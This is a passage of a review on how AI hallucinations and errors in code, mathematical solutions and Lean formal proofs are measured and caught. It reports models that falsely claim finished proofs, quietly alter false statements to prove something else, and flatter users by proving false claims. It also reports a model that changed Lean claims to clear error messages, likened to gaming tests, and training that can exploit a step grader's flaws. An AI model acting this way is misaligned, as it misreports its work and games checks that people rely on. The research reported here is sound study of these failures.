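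A small experiment by Pavel and colleagues shows the same difficulty. They asked models to write a program that turns off a car's windscreen wipers when someone opens the hood. Some programs ran but left the wipers on. Under Lee and colleagues' definitions, this is a failure of functional correctness. Pavel and colleagues instead labelled it a conflict with knowledge of the software library, which Lee and colleagues list under runtime failures. That label may describe the cause correctly, because the models repeatedly confused two similarly named wiper signals, but a test would show only that the wipers stayed on.

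### Requests that no program can satisfy

Like Gao and colleagues, Dasu and colleagues separate hallucinations from ordinary mistakes. They count a fault as an ordinary mistake if a perfect debugger could repair it without changing what the code relies on. If a sorting program stops one item too early, that is a mistake, because the method is real and a small correction fixes it. Importing a nonexistent module is a hallucination, because the debugger would have to remove the import.

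Code presented as a solution to the halting problem is also a hallucination under this definition. The problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this. A model could write a function called `halts` that runs a program for ten seconds and returns "no" if it hasn't finished. The function would pass tests on short programs and simple endless loops. Debugging cannot make it correct because, whatever the time limit, some programs stop just after it.

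Dasu and colleagues built a benchmark of 270 such requests in six programming languages. Some ask for something that a theorem or a contradiction rules out. Others name a package, language feature or other component that doesn't exist. A smaller group covers misspelled names and altered versions of familiar problems. For comparison, the benchmark also has 91 similar requests that a program can satisfy. Seventeen open-weight models, with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters, answered every request once, giving 6,137 responses. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the responses using a note on why each request was impossible. It agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138 responses.

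The models hallucinated on 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. For the remaining 15%, they gave a sound answer, for example by correcting a misspelled name. The hallucination rate ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B. The models refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests, so general caution does not explain their refusals of impossible ones.

The table shows the rates by model size.

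| Parameters | Models | All impossible requests | Ruled out by theory | Plausible but nonexistent components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 4 | 77% | 84% | 88% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 8 | 51% | 49% | 71% |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 40% | 32% | 61% |

Larger models were much better than smaller ones at recognising theoretical impossibilities, but the gap was smaller for invented components. Dasu and colleagues conclude that larger models learn what is impossible but not what does not exist. This supports a distinction between reasoning and knowledge errors, but the evidence has weaknesses. The smaller models were often older, and they ran in a compressed form that may have made them worse. The closest comparison is between the 20-billion and 120-billion versions of gpt-oss. Both had an overall rate of 46%, and the larger one was only slightly better on theory, at 26% against 30%.

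The two groups also overlap. The theoretical group includes invented algorithms such as "Zeta-Gradient BFS", which a model can reject only if it knows that no such algorithm exists. A model may also recognise the halting problem because textbooks describe it, without working out why it has no solution, whereas few texts would list the package names that nobody has used. Part of the gap may therefore arise because people have written more about some impossibilities than others.

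Running the code would usually expose the hallucinations for invented components, since 77% of them involved installing, importing or calling something that doesn't exist. For theoretical impossibilities, only 4% did, while in 80% the code could run but a comment, a name or the explanation made a false claim about it.

For example, one request is for a program that counts exactly how many different values appear in a data stream, using a fixed amount of memory. An exact count requires remembering which values have already appeared, so the memory must grow with the number of different values. A program that stores them in a set would return the right count on every ordinary test, but the claim that it uses a fixed amount of memory would be false.

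In 19% of the hallucinations, the model stated the problem and wrote the code anyway. The share was 29% for the three models with the lowest hallucination rates. Missing knowledge does not fully explain these cases. Models also hallucinated more often when the request was for an example for internal documentation (64%) than when the user said they were learning the language (43%). Each request appeared in only one wording, so part of this difference may come from the tasks themselves. The study included no closed models, so the leading commercial systems may have different rates.

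## Mathematical solutions with a faulty step

Nobody can run a written mathematical solution the way they can run a program. Someone has to read it, and one bad step can spoil everything after it. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, give an example by Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The problem was to find a whole number n from 0 to 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. In essence, the model wrote:

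1. The cosine repeats every 360°.
2. 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. For any angle θ, cos θ = cos (180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos (−28°).
4. An angle and its negative have the same cosine, so cos (−28°) = cos 28°, and n = 28.

The rule in step 3 is false because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. The correct rule is cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which gives n = 152. Step 4 applies a true rule correctly, but to the wrong angle. Both subtractions are correct, so a checker that tests only calculations, as FacTool does, would pass this solution.

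### How errors accumulate

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects one. A solution with n steps then has no errors with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Self-correction changes the result a great deal. If the model finds and fixes a share c of its errors, its error rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c). With p at 99% and c at 90%, the effective accuracy per step is 99.9%, and the chance of completing 100 steps without an uncorrected error rises from 37% to 90%.

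Reasoning models, which write a long draft before they answer, can do this. Zheng and colleagues asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, to review the cosine solution. It tested the rule with θ = 30°, found that cos 30° is positive and cos 150° is negative, and correctly identified the third step as the faulty one. A model can't check a half-remembered birthday this way, because no calculation can show that the date is wrong.

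*A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) describes a method that scores each step of a solution and has the model rewrite the solution from the lowest-scoring step onward. This helps only if the faulty step gets a low score.

### Ways a solution goes wrong

The cosine solution misapplies a rule. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports several other kinds of error, which experts found when they graded eleven reasoning models on the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a high-school contest that requires full proofs.

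One problem was to find all values of k that make a certain formula a whole number in every case. QwQ found that every even k works but gave 2 as its final answer because it misinterpreted the problem as requiring a single number. Petrov and colleagues attribute this error to training that rewards models for putting one final answer in a box.

On the same problem, DeepSeek-R1 miscalculated the sum of the fourth powers of 1, 7, 21, 35, 35, 21, 7 and 1 as 1,894,391 instead of 3,395,016. The correct sum is divisible by 8 but the wrong one isn't, so the model mistakenly ruled out k = 4. In the jacket problem, the error was in the set-up rather than the calculation.

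When it could not solve a problem about sharing cupcakes, Gemini 2.5 Pro invented a "Fair Partition Lemma" and attributed it to a paper that the graders could not find. The lemma is almost exactly the statement that the model had to prove. All four of its attempts at the problem cited works that the graders could not find. Judged by their content, these are knowledge errors, like invented packages, although they occur in the middle of a proof.

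A step can also lack justification. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was asked to prove a fact about a class of polynomials. It worked through one example, with the roots 1, 2, 3 and so on, and concluded that the fact held for the whole class. The conclusion is true, but one example doesn't prove it.

Finally, wrong reasoning can produce a right answer. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct.

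### Matching the final answer

The easiest check is to compare the final answer with a key. The main difficulty is recognising equivalent answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5. MathArena, a project based mainly at ETH Zurich that tests models on new mathematics problems, at first used a program for this, but switched to a language model in August 2026 because the answers had become too complicated for the program. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that the language model graded 99.65% of earlier responses correctly.

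Zheng and colleagues had experts look for errors in solutions with correct final answers. The experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of these solutions for the grade-school word problems in GSM8K and 18.8% for the competition problems in MATH. For two harder sets, they found one in 32.2% (OlympiadBench) and 51.8% (Omni-MATH). The solutions came from open models available in 2024, which may often have guessed at the hardest problems, so the shares are probably lower for current models.

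### Grading each step

Developers also train models to grade solutions. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) distinguishes an outcome reward model, which estimates how likely the final answer is to be right, from a process reward model, which evaluates each step given the question and the earlier steps.

A process reward model needs examples of good and bad steps. For PRM800K, a dataset from 2023, people labelled the steps of model-written solutions to MATH problems. *MM-PRM* (2025) notes that such labelling is slow and expensive. Math-Shepherd, an automatic alternative, has a model complete the solution many times from each step and counts how often these completions reach the right answer. Models often reach right answers through faulty steps, so this method labels some bad steps as good.

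ProcessBench tests graders on 3,400 solutions by twelve models. Graders must find the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. Zheng and colleagues chose the earliest because steps after an error are hard to label. If a solution finds x = 2 when x is 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong number.

Three annotators with doctoral-level mathematics first judged each solution, using a reference solution. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added up to two more annotators, and dropped the solution if no three agreed. They dropped about 30% of solutions this way. The table shows how often the first three annotators agreed on the remaining solutions, and the scores of four automatic graders. The scores combine accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on correct ones, and 100 is perfect.

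| Problem set | Agreement, faulty solutions | Agreement, correct solutions | Math-Shepherd | Grader trained on PRM800K | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% | 47.9 | 68.2 | 79.2 | 93.2 |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% | 29.5 | 62.6 | 63.6 | 88.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 24.8 | 50.7 | 51.4 | 87.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% | 23.8 | 44.3 | 53.5 | 82.4 |

Experts agreed much more readily that a solution was correct than on which step of a faulty one was the first error, partly because a faulty solution has several steps to choose from. Among the graders, o1-mini did best by far, and its performance dropped the least on hard problems. It is a reasoning model that was not trained specifically to grade steps.

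Automatic labels remain a weak substitute for human ones. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low ProcessBench score for a grader trained on automatic labels. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained with a step grader can learn to exploit the grader's flaws, raising its score without reasoning any better.

### Grading whole proofs: the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad

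Many proof problems have no final answer to check, so someone has to grade the whole argument. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov and colleagues gave models the six USAMO problems within hours of their release, so the models could not have been trained on the solutions. Each model tried every problem four times. The four graders had been members of national olympiad teams or finalists in the selection for them. Two graders independently marked each solution out of 7, for a maximum total of 42, using a scheme written by Petrov's team.

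At the time, leading models matched or beat top human contestants on the AIME, the qualifying exam for the USAMO, where each answer is a whole number. On the USAMO, which requires proofs, the best model scored 12.6 points, or 30%. Seven of the eleven models scored below 5%, and only one of those seven models' 168 solutions received full marks. The USAMO is also harder than the AIME, so the need to write proofs explains only part of the gap.

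The most common errors were in logic, such as unjustified steps, while the arithmetic was mostly correct. Some models, o3-mini in particular, skipped crucial steps by calling them trivial. A model often tried the same wrong approach in all four attempts, so its errors were far from independent and running it again helped little. Human contestants usually know when they have failed, but the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, except in two attempts by o3 at one problem.

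Petrov and colleagues then gave three models the marking scheme and a correct solution, and had them grade the same work. The table shows average total scores out of 42 for seven of the models.

| Model that wrote the proofs | Human graders | Claude 3.7 as grader | o3-mini as grader | o4-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
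| o3 | 9.1 | 21.8 | 20.4 | 13.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 9.1 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

o3-mini gave its own proofs more than 20 times the points that the human graders did. o4-mini was closer to the humans but favoured models from OpenAI, its developer. Across all eleven models, it overrated OpenAI's by about 8 points on average and the others by about 3.

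Human graders don't agree perfectly either. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to the same USAMO problems. Two experts gave the same mark in 58% of cases and were within one point of each other in 85%. Their weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

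Graders must also decide how much a proof may leave out. *QEDBench* (2026) therefore has two marking schemes for university-level proofs. One follows the textbook definitions of a particular course. The other lets the writer skip steps that a specialist would find trivial, so an omission that counts as a gap under the first scheme may be acceptable under the second.

### From 30% to full marks

Scores on proofs rose quickly. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025, an advanced version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems and earned 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. According to Dawn, the IMO's president said that graders found its solutions clear and mostly easy to follow. An OpenAI model also reached gold level. However, *MathArena* (2025) reports that none of the models it tested reached 40% on the same problems, even though the best three outperformed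 the top 1% of human participants across all its competitions.

Part of the difference was reliability. Epoch AI looked at five olympiad problems rated 7 on a difficulty scale used by competition enthusiasts. The models MathArena tested had solved each at least once, but not consistently. The gold-level systems solved all three of the IMO problems at this level in their only attempt.

In March 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 95.24% on that year's USAMO, according to Enterprise DNA. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47%. This time a jury of three models graded the solutions, so the results are not strictly comparable with those of 2025, but generous grading is unlikely to explain so large a rise.

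Four months later, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores at the IMO. Xiaohongshu said its perfect score was the first by a language model under the official judging process, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks, NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* reports. Cline, which makes a coding agent, ran the problems on publicly available models. GPT-5.6 Sol's best score was 42 and Claude Fable 5's was 41. The small open model Qwen 3.6 35B reached 16, the same as the median human contestant.

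OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, compared with 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). FrontierMath checks only final answers, but Astra has also contributed to new proofs, including one that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The best previous bound was 240.

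### Proofs of false statements

All these tests use tasks that a model can complete. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, instead asked models to prove false statements. They had GPT-5-mini turn problems from 2025 competitions into false but plausible statements. A former IMO medallist then reviewed and refined the results, leaving 501 statements. One original problem is to find all functions that satisfy a certain equation, and the only solution is the function that is zero everywhere. The altered problem is to prove that another solution exists.

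GPT-5 did best but still "proved" 28.5% of the false statements. Gemini 3 Pro did so for 33.1% and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 70.1%. Five runs of GPT-5-mini graded each response by vote, and they agreed with human labels in 95% of a sample.

GPT-5 was less likely to accept a false statement that called for a proof when it could solve the original problem (20.8%) than when it couldn't (47.2%). But Petrov and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what a user says, because a small model, Qwen3-4B, would argue for whichever side the user chose. When asked to prove the opposite of each false statement, it tried to do so 97.7% of the time. A model that didn't know which side was true might do the same, so this experiment can't distinguish sycophancy from ignorance.

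Telling models to check the statement first lowered the rate, by 34.4 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.1. For Qwen3-4B, repeated self-checking lowered the rate from 55.5% to 43.1%, and adding a warning about sycophancy lowered it further, to 32.1%. Picking the most confident of 16 responses made little difference.

BrokenArXiv, a newer test by Dekoninck and colleagues, uses claims from research mathematics. Since August 2026 these have been earlier conjectures or predictions that a recent paper has refuted. The model has to attempt a proof, and a language model scores the response:

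- 0 points if it claims to have proved the false statement;
- 1 point if it quietly changes the statement and proves the new one;
- 2 points if it admits to changing the statement or to having no complete proof;
- 3 points if it points out that the statement is false.

A model that always admitted ignorance would score 66.7% here, whereas most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for doing so. The table compares the October 2026 results with those on ArXivMath, a test of final answers to research questions.

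| Model | ArXivMath | BrokenArXiv |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0% | 39.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 77.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 38.3% | 49.7% |

Gemini 4 Argon was better than Opus 5.5 at finding right answers but far worse at handling false claims. It would have done better by giving up every time. Being good at mathematics doesn't guarantee that a model will admit failure.

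### Errors that remain in the strongest models

The best models still make mistakes, but some now indicate when an answer is uncertain. In August, none of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses to BrokenArXiv's false statements claimed a proof. The model identified the statement as false in 77 responses and stated in the other 91 that it couldn't prove it. It also gave 13 wrong answers on ArXivMath and presented all of them as guesses. In the earlier USAMO experiment, by contrast, models claimed success almost every time.

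Other leading models still produce supposed proofs of false statements or quietly change the problem. A model may add an assumption and label it "standard", or redefine a term. Every step of the resulting proof can be valid, so a reader has to compare it with the original question to notice that it proves something else.

Finding errors in long proofs also remains difficult. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests checkers on mathematics papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors later corrected a flawed result. The checkers found this benchmark very difficult. False alarms can't be counted exactly, because a step that a checker flags may contain a real error that the authors missed.

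## Proofs checked by computer

A reader can miss a bad step in a long proof, but a proof assistant such as Lean checks every step. To use one, someone has to write the whole argument in a formal language, including details that mathematicians normally skip. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. AI systems now do much of this translation, which is called autoformalization. In September 2026, Anthropic's models wrote a complete 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

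### What the kernel checks

Abramov (2025) introduces Lean in *The Math Is Haunted* with a theorem that fits on one line. With its proof, it can read:

```lean
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := rfl
```

The statement, `2 = 2`, is between the colon and the `:=`. The proof, `rfl`, comes after the `:=`. The name is short for reflexivity, the rule that anything equals itself.

Lean turns every proof, however long, into a proof term, an expression built from axioms, definitions, earlier theorems and rules of logic. The kernel works out what the term proves and compares that with the statement. If someone changes the statement to `2 = 3` and keeps `rfl` as the proof, the two don't match and the kernel rejects it. (In practice, another part of Lean usually reports the error first.)

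Larger proofs mostly rely on earlier theorems. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, contains nearly 300,000 theorems, including the rule that cos(π − x) = −cos x. The model that wrongly solved cos n° = cos 568° left out the minus sign. In Lean, it could not have used Mathlib's rule to justify that step, because the rule gives a different equation.

A proof can also contain `sorry`, a placeholder that can stand in for any missing step. Lean accepts it with a warning and records it as an extra axiom, so checking a proof requires looking at which axioms it uses. Lean's three standard axioms are roughly that equivalent statements are equal, that one can choose an element from any nonempty collection, and that equivalent objects can be treated as equal after they are grouped together.

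If the kernel accepts a proof that uses only these axioms, the formal statement follows from them, unless the kernel has a bug. The security company Trail of Bits showed such a bug in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). The bug affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recommends running several independent checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. He reports that AI models became very good at finding kernel bugs in 2026, but he has not seen an agent try to exploit one unless someone explicitly asked it to.

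A computer check guarantees only the formal proof, not the draft it was based on. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof that ChatGPT drafted and Aristotle, a Lean prover from the company Harmonic, formalized. The researchers noticed only afterwards that the draft was wrong. It relied on a function that was supposed to give different outputs for different inputs, but didn't. When they translated the Lean proof back into ordinary language, they found that Aristotle had replaced the function with one that worked.

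### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. The formal statement is essentially `∀ x y z n : ℕ, n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n`, where ∀ means "for all". This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the result that xⁿ + yⁿ never equals zⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, although it compiles.

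This mistake would be noticed when nobody managed to prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the checker will accept the proof. John Baez reports that Aristotle "solved" problem 480 in an online collection of Paul Erdős's problems with a trivial proof that exploited an error in the formal statement.

Problem 124 in the same collection is a subtler case, because the formal statement was close to what Erdős had written. The problem asks whether every large enough whole number is a sum of numbers of a certain kind. In November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave a Lean version to Aristotle, which proved it within hours. Thomas Bloom, who runs the collection, confirmed on the Lean community's forum that the proof was correct, but explained that Erdős had asked two versions of the question (Lean Zulip's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025)).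 Aristotle had solved the easier version, which came from two 1997 problem collections, while the harder version from a 1996 paper Erdős wrote with three co-authors remained open.

The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, explained that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, and that without it the problem followed from a known result called Brown's criterion. Bloom speculated that Erdős may have meant the harder version and miswritten it. If so, the mistake was Erdős's, and a perfect translation into Lean would have preserved it.

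The Lean version had a flaw of its own, an unintended extra hypothesis. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that Aristotle's proof didn't use this hypothesis. The paper describes the collection of formal problem statements that Alexeev used, which Google DeepMind maintains.

### How often translations go wrong

Models can misstate a problem when they translate it into Lean, even if the syntax is valid. *Lean-GAP* (2026) notes that for FormalMATH, a 2025 benchmark, a check of whether the translation kept the problem's meaning rejected 60.7% of the Lean statements that had valid syntax.

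In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had models translate 227 statements from university textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. On a random sample, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases. For the two newest systems in the table, only GPT-5.2 scored the translations.

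| System | Compiled | Accepted | Compiled but confirmed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.2 with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 1.3% |

The last column counts only rejected translations that a second review confirmed as wrong. People did this review for GPT-5.2 with tools, and two AI models did it for the other systems.

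The most useful tool for GPT-5.2 was Lean's error messages. With these alone, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203, and the number accepted rose from 45 to 127. But the number that compiled but failed the check of meaning also rose, from 9 to 76. A model given an error message can remove the error by changing the claim, much as a coding agent can write code that passes the tests without doing the task.

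Some mistranslations come from Lean's conventions. According to one textbook statement, a nonempty set of matrices that is closed under products and inverses must contain the identity matrix. But Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so in the Lean version, the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition without containing the identity. The three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, so even people can overlook the problem or disagree about how much it matters. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) warns of a similar convention for integrals. Textbooks give the integral of sin x / x over all real numbers as π, but in Lean it is 0 because the integral converges only conditionally.

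The newest models seem to make far fewer of these mistakes. The second review attributed only 4 of their 54 rejections to mistranslation and the rest to the judge or to defective textbook statements. But nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, the models may have seen the textbooks in training, and Opus 5.5 helped to review its own work.

Research problems are harder to state in Lean than textbook exercises. An audit of 100 statements in *Formal Conjectures* found 14 that did not match the intended problem. Seven of these were at least as hard as the intended problem and four were impossible to prove, so only three risked giving credit for an easier result. Contributors have fixed 291 errors across the full collection of 7,559 statements. In 83% of them, the person or model writing the Lean version had misrepresented the source text or misunderstood one of Lean's conventions.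 Only 16 errors came from the source itself.

Reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics read each new statement in the collection. Contributors prove simple facts about new definitions to check that they behave as expected. The maintainers also run AI provers on the statements, because an unexpectedly easy proof or disproof usually reveals a misstatement. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of 68 open conjectures, one author reviewed every statement that a model had translated.

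### Checking the AI proofs of 2026

The major AI proofs of 2026 differed in how much of the proof was formal. In May, ChatGPT disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture with an ordinary written argument, and mathematicians who had early access vouched for it (Xena, *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, 2026). Buzzard writes there that he heard of a Lean version less than a week later.

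In September, OpenAI announced, with a Lean proof, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI took the formal statement from the collection *Formal Conjectures* and changed only technical details such as notation, so the statement it proved was not its own. Other researchers similarly confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem against statements already in the collection.

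OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October was less uniform. About 45% came with some Lean code. In a post on Xena, Buzzard counts around 38 theorems, out of 290 with Lean code, for which the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only Corollary 5.4. A sign error has led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code.

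Even a complete formal proof can leave a lot for people to read. The company Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it, since a wrong definition would probably make it false.

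The Riemann hypothesis was easier to check in this respect. It says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude, in the form of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after four checks that Buzzard had described the week before:

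1. **The statement is right.** It was already in Mathlib, and experts had examined it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe this work in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matches Alpöge's theorem.
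4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

Alpöge's release also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a larger family of functions. The certificate doesn't extend to this part, as the Chinese news site 科学网 points out in *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026). The formal statements of the generalized hypothesis were new, so readers had to examine them from scratch. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause and finds that two of them depend on a strict inequality. Without the strict inequality, those two would cover known zeros off the line and would be false.

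The checks establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they don't explain why. Alpöge published a four-page note with the code, but not the written version of the proof, which runs to more than 250,000 pages. The same day, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without Lean. Readers using AI models reported problems in that draft within hours, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

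### Programs with proofs

Lean is also a programming language, so people can use it to prove that a program meets a specification, a formal description of what the program should do. Unlike a test suite, such a proof can cover every input the specification allows. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, gives an example in his slides, *Lean* (de Moura, 2026). A general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean, checked that the new code passed the library's test suite, and then proved the code correct "for every possible input".

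The theorem that de Moura displayed in May is more specific. It guarantees that compressing and then decompressing any input smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte) returns the original. It doesn't guarantee that the compressed version is smaller, so a "compressor" and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it.

A specification can differ from what the programmer intended, just as a formal theorem can differ from the problem someone had in mind. ChatGPT's function for finding the shared elements of two lists returned the right elements in the wrong order. No one could prove that it met a specification requiring sorted output, but the faulty function would have a valid proof if the specification left out the order.

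Verifying existing software adds another translation. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes converting cryptographic code from Rust into Lean and having AI systems prove that the result matches mathematical definitions from separate libraries. The proof is about the Lean version, so it applies to the Rust program only if the conversion preserved the program's behaviour.

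AI can also write the specifications. In *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), AI agents studied three real codebases, chose what to prove and wrote the proofs with almost no human help. They produced more than 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone autopilot. But if a model is wrong about what a program is for, it can write a specification with the same error, and the kernel will accept a proof that the program meets it.

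### Why no kernel can check a birthday

A person's date of birth can also be written as a formal statement. But it doesn't follow from the axioms of mathematics, so the only way to prove it in Lean is to add an assumption, such as the contents of a birth register. The kernel would then confirm that the date follows from the register, even if the register gave the wrong date.

Adding more documents as assumptions doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to decide which to trust. If two reputable websites give different dates for Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve, no rule of logic determines which is right. A mathematical theorem can be proved without evidence from documents once people have agreed on the axioms and definitions.

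A proof assistant can still catch some knowledge errors. Graders had to search for the paper that Gemini 2.5 Pro cited for its invented "Fair Partition Lemma". In Lean, a reference to a lemma that isn't in any imported library causes an error, and a model that states the lemma itself has to prove it. The kernel can also check a calculation of someone's age from their date of birth, but it has to take the date as given.

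## HalluHard and OpenHalDet: the same tests across several domains

Most of the studies so far looked at one kind of error, each with its own models, questions and checker, which makes it hard to compare a model's record on facts with its record on code. Two benchmarks from 2026 each cover several domains. HalluHard (Fan and colleagues, February) measures how often models make unsupported claims in conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. OpenHalDet (Li, Fang and colleagues, June) tests whether the same detectors can pick out wrong answers to factual questions, mathematics problems and programming exercises.

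### Three-turn conversations in four domains

HalluHard starts from 950 seed questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of AI tools for lawyers. GPT-5-mini wrote the questions about research from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers were obscure, with 5 to 30 citations, and half had more than 1,000. The coding questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir. One asks for five Scala libraries that keep a cluster of computers in sync by a particular method.

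The model under test answers a seed question. A second model, playing the user, then reads the conversation and asks a follow-up. It does this twice, so each conversation has three answers. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

For law, research and medicine, the judge checks individual claims:

1. It extracts claims that come with a cited source.
2. It searches the web for up to five rounds, stopping when it has enough evidence.
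3. It fetches the full text of the best pages and PDFs and keeps the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. GPT-5-mini decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge and cited the SimpleQA paper. The paper exists, so the citation passes, but the claim fails because SimpleQA questions had to have answers that do not change over time.

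The judge rejects claims that are only partly supported and citations with a wrong detail. It rejected one citation to pages 637–644 of a journal because the article ended on page 645, though a human annotator accepted it. Some claims counted as hallucinated are therefore true but have a slightly wrong reference. A person who reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions on legal claims agreed with 94% of its verdicts on the citation and 86% on the content.

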